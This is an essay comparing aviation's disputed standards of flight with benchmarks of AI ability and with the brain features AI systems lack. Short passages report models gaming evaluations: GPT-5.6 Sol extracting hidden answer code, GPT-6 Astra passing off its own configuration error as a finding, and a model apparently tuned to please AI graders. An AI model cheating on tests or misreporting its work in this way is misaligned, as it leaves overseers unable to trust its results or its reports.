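Aviation's measure of success was less settled than it looks now. In 1890 the French engineer Clément Ader left the ground in a steam-powered machine and travelled about 50 metres at roughly the height of a kerb. Most historians call this a hop, because Ader could neither keep the machine up nor control it. Orville Wright later gave stricter conditions for a flight, which required the machine to raise itself by its own power, carry a man forward without losing speed, and land at a point as high as its starting point. They exclude gliders and jumps from a hill, and his own 120-foot flight of 1903 satisfies them.

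The early prizes used other rules:

| Prize | Requirement | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Archdeacon Cup | 25 metres | Alberto Santos-Dumont, October 1906 |
| Aéro-Club de France prize | 100 metres | Santos-Dumont, November 1906 |
| Deutsch-Archdeacon Grand Prix | 1 kilometre, returning to the start | Henry Farman, January 1908 |
| *Scientific American* trophy | 1 kilometre in a straight line, with an unassisted take-off | Glenn Curtiss, July 1908 |

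The Wrights won none of these, although they had flown 24 miles in circles over a field near Dayton in October 1905. From 1904 they usually launched their aeroplane with a falling weight that pulled it along a rail, which the *Scientific American* rules did not allow. The magazine offered them the first attempt anyway, and Orville declined. The rule had a good purpose, since a prize for distance alone could go to something like Dileep George's catapult, but it also shut out the best aeroplane in the world. Some admirers of Santos-Dumont, especially in Brazil, still argue that he was first because his machine took off on wheels. (The 1903 Flyer used a rail but no falling weight, and took off into a wind of more than 20 miles per hour.)

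The longest dispute was over Samuel Langley's Aerodrome, which had fallen into the Potomac twice in 1903 despite its superb engine. In 1914 the Smithsonian Institution, which Langley had headed, let Glenn Curtiss rebuild it. Curtiss was fighting the Wrights in court over their patent, and it would have helped him to show that an older machine could fly. He altered the wings and their bracing, added floats, and made short hops over a lake in New York State. The Smithsonian then exhibited the Aerodrome as the first man-carrying aeroplane "capable of sustained free flight". Orville Wright was so angry that he sent the Flyer to a museum in London in 1928. The Smithsonian withdrew its claim in 1942, after publishing a list of Curtiss's changes, and the Flyer returned to the United States in 1948.

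Nearly all these arguments were about where to set a threshold, which matters more to historians and lawyers than to engineers. Greater distance, height and time in the air are better, and anyone can measure them with a tape measure and a stopwatch. These measures also worked at every stage, from a five-foot kite to a 24-mile flight. Many people in France doubted the Wrights' reports until August 1908, when Wilbur flew circles near Le Mans and leading French aviators conceded within days. Even the Smithsonian claimed only that the Aerodrome could have flown in 1903, since everyone knew that it hadn't.

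### Definitions of intelligence

People who study AI disagree about what scale to measure intelligence on, as well as where on it success begins. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2022), the technology writer Mike Loukides points out that we ask parrots to be intelligent about numbers and words, but never ask people to remember where they put 80,000 seeds, as a boreal chickadee can. He concludes that intelligence has no single definition and doesn't need one. In his view, engineers work towards specific benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and it doesn't matter whether these have anything to do with intelligence.

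A forecaster who gives a date for human-level AI needs to say what would count, because the same model can qualify under one definition but not another. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. By that standard, Mollick judges Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to be "almost" AGI. But his definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs.

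Benchmarks avoid the question of definition, but once developers train systems to do well on a test, the score can rise without the ability it was meant to measure. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student to pass a particular exam. They add that benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, which makes AI look more useful than it is. Some tests are also badly made. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found flaws in three, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

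The AI researcher François Chollet made a deeper objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or practice. Intelligence, on his definition, is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

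Suppose two programs start with almost no built-in knowledge and reach the same level at a game, one after 100 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. By this formula the faster learner is about a hundred times as intelligent, though a spectator could not tell them apart.

Chollet's full definition is exact, but it relies on the length of the shortest program that solves a problem, and no procedure can find that length in general. Researchers therefore need a practical test in its place. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that our sprawling idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. An employer may not care how a system got its skills if the job stays the same. Chollet's measure matters more for work that keeps changing, which is also why Ajeya Cotra cared about data efficiency.

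### Three attempts to measure general ability

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistics on human mental tests. It covers ten abilities, each worth 10 percent:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
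|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The separate scores are more informative than the total, which depends on the decision to average them. If general intelligence requires all of these abilities, as flight requires both lift and control, the lowest score would be a better measure, and GPT-5's lowest score is zero. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a model that could prove a famous conjecture would score no higher.

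ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, comes closer to measuring how efficiently a system learns. Its small turn-based games have no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The organisers tested about 500 members of the public, and people were able to solve every game. Willison dates the release to March 2026, and R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch.

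Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. On 96 percent of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who finished them. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. The score depends heavily on the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves, but 62.7 percent with standard software that lets a model carry forward only its own notes.

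ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but not AGI, because the games are closed puzzles with fixed rules. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, had already warned that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet's formula also includes the experience that went into training a model, but the action count covers only the model's experience with each new game. So the result is strong evidence that a trained model can learn a new game from little practice, but it doesn't show that training such a model takes little data.

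A third measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, which gives models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's horizon h is the length of task that it completes half the time. The usual method fits a curve of this form, where t is the human time for a task and β sets how steeply success falls:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours succeeds at 91 percent of 4-hour tasks and 9 percent of 400-hour tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have horizons of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

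Hours are a more natural unit than marks out of ten, but unlike metres, they do not provide an even scale of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

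Models can also cheat. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of its tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends heavily on how METR treats cheating attempts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Cost is one likely obstacle, since timing a person on a month-long task means paying them for a month.

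All of these tests show that AI is improving, since newer models do much better on each of them. They are much less useful for estimating how far AI still is from human level.

### From checked proofs to research judgement

Formal mathematics probably has the clearest measure of success of any intellectual field. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a language called Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the rules. The result is yes or no, takes little effort to obtain, and does not depend on the grader's taste. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to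 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People still have to choose which theorems are worth proving, but the checker can then establish whether a machine has proved them.

Judging research proposals is close to the opposite extreme. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced researchers scored model-written proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their estimated agreement with colleagues rose from 53 percent before discussion to 68 percent for the judgements they felt strongly about afterwards. Baig and his colleagues kept only strong judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher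 would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on other tests. Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in November, and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two scored near chance and one below it.

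The result is weaker evidence about models than it seems. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. A perfect judge would not score 100 percent either. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and the label and a second researcher are each right with the same probability q, independently of each other. Then:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77, so q ≈ 0.87

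On these assumptions, a perfect judge would agree with only about 87 percent of the labels. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The commenter thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered view.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a related skill with a much clearer test. Its eight machine-learning problems include choosing training data for a language model. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI system writes all the code. The model and human experts each get up to 40 hours on one AI chip, and a hidden dataset determines their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing each needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best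 expert attempts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

So models look poor at research judgement when measured against expert opinion, but better than experts when measured against results that arrive within days. The comparison isn't perfect, because choosing an experiment on a fixed problem is a narrower task than choosing the problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) examines the wider choice by comparing more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers researchers later published. Models were fairly good at finding the directions a field would take, but worse at turning them into the concrete approaches people pursued. However, the benchmark rewards agreement with what people did, so a model with better ideas than the field would lose marks for them.

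Ordinary office work lies between these extremes. Hong and colleagues gave models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI and marked the results as they would an employee's. The best models met 65 percent of the requirements and were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard.

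| Task | Standard of success | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| The strategy game *Slay the Spire* (Mantell and Stewart) | Winning the game | Over 90% of runs won at base difficulty |
| Machine-learning experiments (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Score on hidden data | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |
| Work at Epoch AI (Hong and colleagues) | Requirements for employees | 65% met |
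| Choosing between safety proposals (Baig and colleagues) | Agreement with experts | 60%, against 77% for people |

### Whether progress follows the measure

We should expect this pattern if a clear measure speeds up progress, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. A proof checker can reward millions of attempts a day, while a panel of safety researchers could not judge a thousand. In September 2026, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted much the same pattern in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the model impressive but expected it to do best where a computer can verify the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

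Ease of measurement may not be the only reason for faster progress in mathematics and programming. Both fields have a great deal of written material, and everything a system needs can fit in its input. An employee at Epoch AI, by contrast, draws on knowledge a model may not be given, such as the house style, the history of a project and what the manager dislikes. Companies also chose to focus on mathematics and programming, partly because success there is impressive or profitable. Poor measures both slow progress and hide it. A test with 92 noisy pairs could easily have missed any modest improvement in models' ability to judge proposals since August.

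In some cases, progress has not depended on having a clear measure of success. Anyone can see whether a robot has carried a parcel from a van into a house, yet Rodney Brooks saw no real progress on that task. Attempts with a robot are slow and expensive, so a clear measure helps less. Chatbots became fluent at conversation even though it has no exact standard of success. Even where computers can check much of the work, a model's lead in one field need not carry over to another. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the highest score on record for mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

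A clear measure probably helps a great deal when trials are also cheap, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The choice of measure also affects how fast progress appears to be. In the same TasteVal experiments, the models' efficiency relative to experts has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months.

### Prediction as a target

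Fluent conversation suggests one reply to the critics: developers didn't need a measure of intelligence as long as they had a precise target that a system could reach only by becoming more capable in many ways. Predicting the next token was such a target. Every token in a training text is a test with a known answer, so a trillion tokens provide a trillion tests without human graders. Doing a calculation helps a model predict its last line, and keeping track of what a character knows helps it predict what the character will say. Models trained this way can translate, program and answer questions about law, and nobody had to define general intelligence or list its parts to build them.

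Aviation, like AI, had no single measure of success. In the wind tunnel, the Wrights measured lift and drag rather than flight itself, and their measurements helped them build an aeroplane. Their example is a strong reply to the claim that AI cannot advance until people agree on what intelligence is.

The counterargument is that prediction is only a proxy for what people want. If many people write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a good predictor gives that sentence a high probability even though it's false. A perfect predictor of bad legal advice would produce bad legal advice. Developers therefore train models further with rewards for correct or helpful answers. Where no program can check the answer, the reward often comes from people or another AI model, and this reward is also a proxy for what people want.

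A rough proxy can still be very useful. Suppose developers generate 1,000 candidate answers whose quality follows a bell curve, and pick the best. With an exact measure, the winner will on average be 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical answer. If the grader adds random errors as large as the real differences in quality, the winner will still be 2.3 standard deviations better, about 70 percent of the possible gain. But if one candidate in 200 contains a trick that earns it top marks regardless of quality, a batch of 1,000 will usually contain several, and one of them will win. More searching then makes the result worse, because it turns up more tricks.

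In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes something like this in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's successor to the model that mastered the ARC games. He finds it able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. He thinks it has become very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback on the model has been negative.

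The Wrights could quickly find out whether their proxies were reliable, because within a year of the wind-tunnel tests they were flying a glider based on the results. A developer can test software written by a model almost as quickly by running it. But if the model's job is to choose research directions or run a company, it may take years to learn whether the choices the grader rated highly were good.

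## Which features of the brain AI systems have done without

Daniel Kokotajlo asked anyone who argues from a feature of the brain to show that AI needs it. In 2021, whether AI needed a given feature was mostly a matter of opinion. By December 2026, AI systems could write software, prove theorems and help with research, so we can check which features they lack. If a system without spikes writes a good program, programming doesn't require spikes. But if it fails at something, it is much harder to tell whether the missing spikes are the cause, because the system also lacks glia, a body and many other things.

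| Feature of the brain | Do leading AI systems have it? | What they may lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | No | Energy |
| Local learning rules | No | Learning while in use |
| Glial cells, chemistry inside neurons | No | Nothing anyone has identified |
| Growth and repair | No | Perhaps room for new skills |
| Learning throughout life | Barely, through notes and long inputs | Experience that builds up in a job |
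| A body | Language models don't | Skill at physical work |
| Energy efficiency | No | Money |
| Data efficiency | Not in training, but often on short new tasks | Skill where data is scarce |

### Signals, chemistry and the learning rule

Spikes save energy in a brain because they are rare. Zador and colleagues point out that a typical neuron in the cortex may fire less than once a second, and that a spike uses several orders of magnitude more energy than not firing. Units in artificial networks pass ordinary numbers instead, and no leading language model uses spikes. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) list combining spikes with large models among the field's open problems.

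Some large models do use the idea of keeping most of the network inactive. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Switching fully to spikes might even waste energy on present hardware. AI chips multiply large blocks of numbers efficiently but handle scattered ones poorly, and Fellous and colleagues concede that any scheme that reads memory unpredictably will lose some efficiency. They suggest that regular, layer-by-layer updates may remain the best compromise.

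AI systems also lack glial cells and the chemistry inside neurons. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, finds it remarkable that networks can imitate advanced parts of human cognition without glia or the many types of inhibitory neuron. Most real neurons either excite their targets or inhibit them, whereas an artificial unit can do both. Researchers have built networks that follow the biological rule, and according to Etter these can learn as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided the inhibitory units keep the excitatory signals centred and within a standard range. The rule brought these networks no obvious benefit.

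The learning rule is a more interesting difference, because here engineers have something that the brain probably lacks. Networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each unit contributed to an error. For a unit that feeds one output, the calculation is:

blame = error at the output × weight of the connection to the output × slope of the unit's function

Backpropagation calculates a unit's share of the error by multiplying the error, the connection's weight and the unit's slope. With an error of 0.5, a weight of 0.8 and a slope of 1, that share is 0.4, and the computer adjusts the unit's incoming weights accordingly. A neuron would have trouble doing this because its synapses carry signals one way and it has no known means of reading the exact strength of a connection at the far end. Backpropagation also separates learning from use, which brains don't seem to do.

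Feedback alignment replaces each true weight in the backpropagation formula with a fixed random number. The network can still learn because its forward weights gradually align well enough with the random ones. Another method keeps only the sign of each weight, and Etter reports that it sometimes comes close to backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues showed in 2018 that feedback alignment does much worse on ImageNet. Backpropagation remains the best known method for training large networks.

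Backpropagation has no counterpart in the brain, just as the Wrights' propeller had none in birds. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise the method in the 1980s, suggested in 2023 that it might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's, because language models hold far more facts than any person while using far fewer connections.

### Memory, repair and bodies

Kokotajlo's Longs, the character who expects AI to take a long time, also mentioned growing new neurons and "repurposing" after damage. A trained network does not grow or heal, but it has much less need to than an animal, because a technician can replace a broken chip and reload the network from a file. Networks also tolerate damage quite well. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh deleted more than half of the weights in a language model with 175 billion parameters and barely changed its accuracy at predicting text.

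Learning throughout life is a much more serious omission. Fellous and colleagues observe that brains learn over many timescales, from seconds to years, while a language model has only two. It goes through a long, expensive training, and then its weights stay fixed while it is in use. If developers continue training it on new material, gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the current error, including weights that store older skills. The resulting loss of those skills is called catastrophic forgetting. Fellous and colleagues think new neurons and changing connections might help, as might a mix of fast-changing and slow-changing synapses.

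Developers mostly work around the problem. They mix old data with the new, train a replacement model every few months, and let models keep written notes. These workarounds help a lot, but they depend on what the model can retain. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep only its notes. An employee of five years has learned a great deal that nobody wrote down. Of the features on Longs's list, lifelong learning is therefore the one that AI most likely still needs, although a better system of notes might be enough.

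The evidence on whether AI needs a body is mixed. In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that language models struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense because they had no experience of the real world. Models have since become much better at reasoning without acquiring bodies, so most of that improvement evidently didn't require one. But Zador and colleagues also noted that AI could beat anyone at chess, while no machine could walk to the shelf, take down the chess set and set up the pieces. Robots are still bad at such tasks. Fellous and colleagues attribute this partly to software derived from language models, which works in turns, whereas a robot has to control its limbs continuously. Solving this might require learning with a body, or just faster controllers and more recordings of movement.

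### Energy

A brain that runs on 20 watts for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, uses 5.6 megawatt-hours. Zador and colleagues give the energy for training GPT-3 as over 1,000 megawatt-hours, about 180 times as much. The gap has since grown enormously. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in July 2026, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If its chips averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and each drew 1,000 watts, including cooling, training used:

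5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) × 1 kilowatt ≈ 350 million kilowatt-hours

The energy used to train the model would run about 60,000 brains for 32 years each. But a company trains a model once and can then serve any number of people with copies of it. Shared among 100 million users, the training energy comes to 3.5 kilowatt-hours each, about what one brain uses in a week. Brains can't be copied this way, so every animal has to grow and educate its own. The brain is energy-efficient, but engineers were able to build useful AI without matching that efficiency by spending money.

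### How much a learner has to read

Kokotajlo took the objection about data efficiency most seriously, and the raw gap between AI and humans has widened since he wrote. The organisers of BabyLM, an annual contest in training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The table converts tokens to words at three-quarters of a word per token.

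| Learner | Training text | Words, compared with a 13-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Child aged 13 | under 100 million words | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens | over 2,000 times |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 15 trillion tokens | over 110,000 times |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 36 trillion tokens | over 270,000 times |

Patel and Han write of hundreds of trillions of tokens for the largest models, which would put the ratio above a million.

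These numbers are higher than the amount of text a model needs. Patel and Han explain that developers train the leading models on up to 100 times as much data as would be best for a given amount of training compute, because a smaller network trained on more data takes less compute to run afterwards. The models also learn more than any 13-year-old has, including dozens of languages, law, medicine and programming.

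Text also leaves out most of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has already received about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. About 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second, deliver about 10¹⁴ bytes over 16,000 waking hours. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, at three or four bytes each, comes to about the same. However, children born blind learn to talk at a fairly normal pace, so visual data can't be the main reason children need so few words.

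Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University (2024) tested how much a machine could learn from what one child saw and heard. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of six months and two years, and trained a network to match the frames with the words spoken at the time. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It had no built-in knowledge of objects or grammar, though it learned only a small vocabulary and was far from able to hold a conversation.

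BabyLM tests language more broadly. Entrants train their models on either 10 million or 100 million words. The winning design in the first contest, in 2023, scored higher on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many of those tests concern grammar, so a small amount of text seems to be enough to learn much of grammar, but it doesn't give a model anything close to a teenager's knowledge. In 2024 the entries that used more computation on the same text generally did better, and no entry beat the organisers' own models in the part that added pictures. The 2025 rules limited most entrants to ten passes through the text.

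The link between computation and data efficiency suggests why the leading models use so much text. For years, text was nearly free and chips were expensive, so developers had little reason to economise on text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford studied the opposite case, limiting themselves to 200 million tokens but using as much computing as they liked. Models trained in the ordinary way soon began to memorise the text. The researchers fixed this by penalising large weights about 30 times as strongly as usual, then averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the loss this combination would reach with unlimited computing.

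A factor of five is small compared with a gap of 100,000, but Kim and his colleagues achieved it with fairly simple changes. Brains also have far more connections relative to their experience than models do. A brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and lives for a few billion seconds, so it has tens of thousands of synapses for each second of experience. Kimi K2 had about 15 tokens for each parameter. Most AI research has studied learners with few connections relative to their experience, and a learner with the brain's ratio may need different methods.

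Progress has been faster in games. In 2013 DeepMind began training a program called DQN on Atari games, and its standard run takes 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play per game. In October 2021, nine months after Kokotajlo's essay, EfficientZero came close to DQN's performance with two hours of play per game, 500 times less. It did this by learning a model of each game and using the model to plan. On a set of 26 games, its median score was slightly above that of human testers who had also practised for about two hours. Longs had expected such data efficiency to take decades. Atari games are simple, but the result is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a current weakness will last a long time.

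Cotra and Denain found that the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss recently sped up sevenfold, with perplexity going from falling about 2 percent a year to about 14 percent. OpenAI did not publish how many tokens each model was trained on, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning more from each token and how much from more text or larger networks.

The measurement is open to some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If tokens became longer, each would be harder to predict, and an improved model could appear no better. That would exaggerate the contrast between the slow years and the fast one. OpenAI also admits that it used little test text. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is probably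 real.

All of this concerns how much experience it takes to produce a learner. Ajeya Cotra's argument began with a claim about the finished learner, which would have to pick up new skills about as fast as a person. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that the best models now do this on short tasks, but they can't keep a skill in their weights and build on it for a year. For the jobs Cotra had in mind, such as managing a company, the models' lack of data efficiency now looks like mostly a lack of lifelong learning. Models may also learn more slowly in fields unlike anything in their training text, and results on a set of closed puzzles can't rule that out.

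### How the forecast has done

Kokotajlo's Shorty predicted transformative AI within a few years of the human-lifetime milestone, when developers can train a brain-sized network for as long as a human childhood or lifetime. On the usual estimate that takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Google's PaLM, which the company announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token:

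6 × 5.4 × 10¹¹ × 7.8 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Microsoft and Nvidia had come close the previous October with a model that took about 9 × 10²³ operations to train, by the same formula. Training Grok 4 later took 500 times the milestone. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training runs of late 2026 may therefore use much more compute than Grok 4's, but companies rarely publish the figures.

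ChatGPT appeared seven months after PaLM. Within five years of ChatGPT's release, AI systems were doing a good deal of the programming at the companies that make them, and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. This would have surprised many people who, in 2021, expected AI to take a long time. But by December 2026 nothing comparable to the industrial revolution had happened, which was the standard Shorty had set.

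Whether Shorty's time is running out depends on the estimate of the brain's computing rate.

| Milestone (FLOP) | When the largest known runs passed it |
|---|---|
| 10²² | By 2020, with GPT-3 |
| 10²⁴ | By April 2022, with PaLM |
| 10²⁶ | By July 2025, with Grok 4 |
| 10³⁰ | About 2030, if growth continues at fivefold a year |

If the value is 10²², Shorty's few years are over and the prediction failed, but if it is 10²⁶, they have barely begun. Kokotajlo never chose a value, and all of these lie within the range that Joseph Carlsmith considered possible.

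Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, about 1 percent of the number of synapses in the brain (100 trillion). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models, but even a network ten times as large as Kimi K2 would have only a tenth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Developers have increased training far more than size. From GPT-3 to Kimi K2, the number of parameters grew about sixfold, while the compute used in the largest known training runs grew nearly 1,600-fold.

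AI developers could have built a brain-sized network. In 2022 a Chinese team reported that its software, BaGuaLu, could train a network of 174 trillion parameters on a Sunway supercomputer, but this was a demonstration of the machine's capacity, and nobody gave the network anything close to a lifetime of training. With about a quarter of the compute used to train PaLM, a company could have trained a network of 100 trillion parameters on about a billion tokens, equivalent to one token a second for 32 years. The scaling law predicts that such a network would have performed poorly.

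If transformative AI arrives soon, Shorty will have been right about the date for partly the wrong reason, as the nineteenth-century Shorty was about paddling wings. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's figures suggest its pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later and was much more capable. Nearly all the improvement came from what OpenAI did after pretraining, especially teaching models to reason at length. One can call that more training time, but it is hardly what most people meant in 2021 by making networks bigger.

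### Research without a brain

The companies that build AI now use it for some of their own research, which tests more than a benchmark does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

Results varied widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models. Agents also have trouble with longer tasks. In September, a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished successfully (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its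 own work*).

These figures do not mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research. Staff decide what to hand over, and they probably keep the work they expect an agent to do badly. This selection could also hide progress, because people give harder tasks to better agents. OpenAI also produced the estimates, which concern its own products.

Most of the missing brain features on Longs's list don't fit the pattern of the agents' failures. The agents have no glia, spikes or local learning rules when they watch a training run, yet they succeed at that four times out of five. A missing feature can explain why they do better at some tasks than others only if some tasks depend on it much more. Lifelong memory could be such a feature, since engineers who write the code for running models learn the quirks of a large system over months. But this code may also just be hard, and the agents may need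 more training on it. Their weakness at judging research proposals has several possible explanations too.

Inefficiency may matter most for its effect on cost. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. Electricity is a small part of these costs, and OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models. Still, AI labour at the frontier costs much more than a calculation from watts and wages alone would suggest.

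### What engineers copied after all

AI's success has drawn partly on ideas about the brain. The artificial unit descends from a simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. Zador and colleagues point out that John von Neumann drew on what little was known of the brain when he set out the design of the modern computer.

Convolution is the clearest later case of borrowing from the brain. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular angle in a small part of the scene, and other cells that respond to the same edge over a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network based on this arrangement, in which the same small detector scans the whole picture. Connecting every point of a picture 224 points wide and high to a layer of the same size takes about 2.5 billion weights, while a shared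 detector three points wide and high needs nine. Convolutional networks started the deep-learning boom in 2012, half a century after Hubel and Wiesel's discovery.

Later work made convolution less important. In 2020 a team at Google led by Alexey Dosovitskiy trained transformers to recognise pictures without it. The transformers did slightly worse than good convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The idea from the cat's brain helped a great deal when data was scarce, and developers could later do without it by using more data. Similarly, the Wrights took wing twisting from birds, and their successors replaced it with ailerons.

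Reinforcement learning came from the study of animals, though more from their behaviour than from their brains. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a rule that learns from surprises:

surprise = reward now + discounted value of the next situation − value expected before

If a monkey gets juice it did not expect, the surprise is positive. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, the light causes the surprise instead, and if the juice then fails to appear, the surprise is negative. In the 1990s researchers found that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern closely, so the mathematics helped to explain the brain, much as the theory of wings, once worked out, helped to explain birds.

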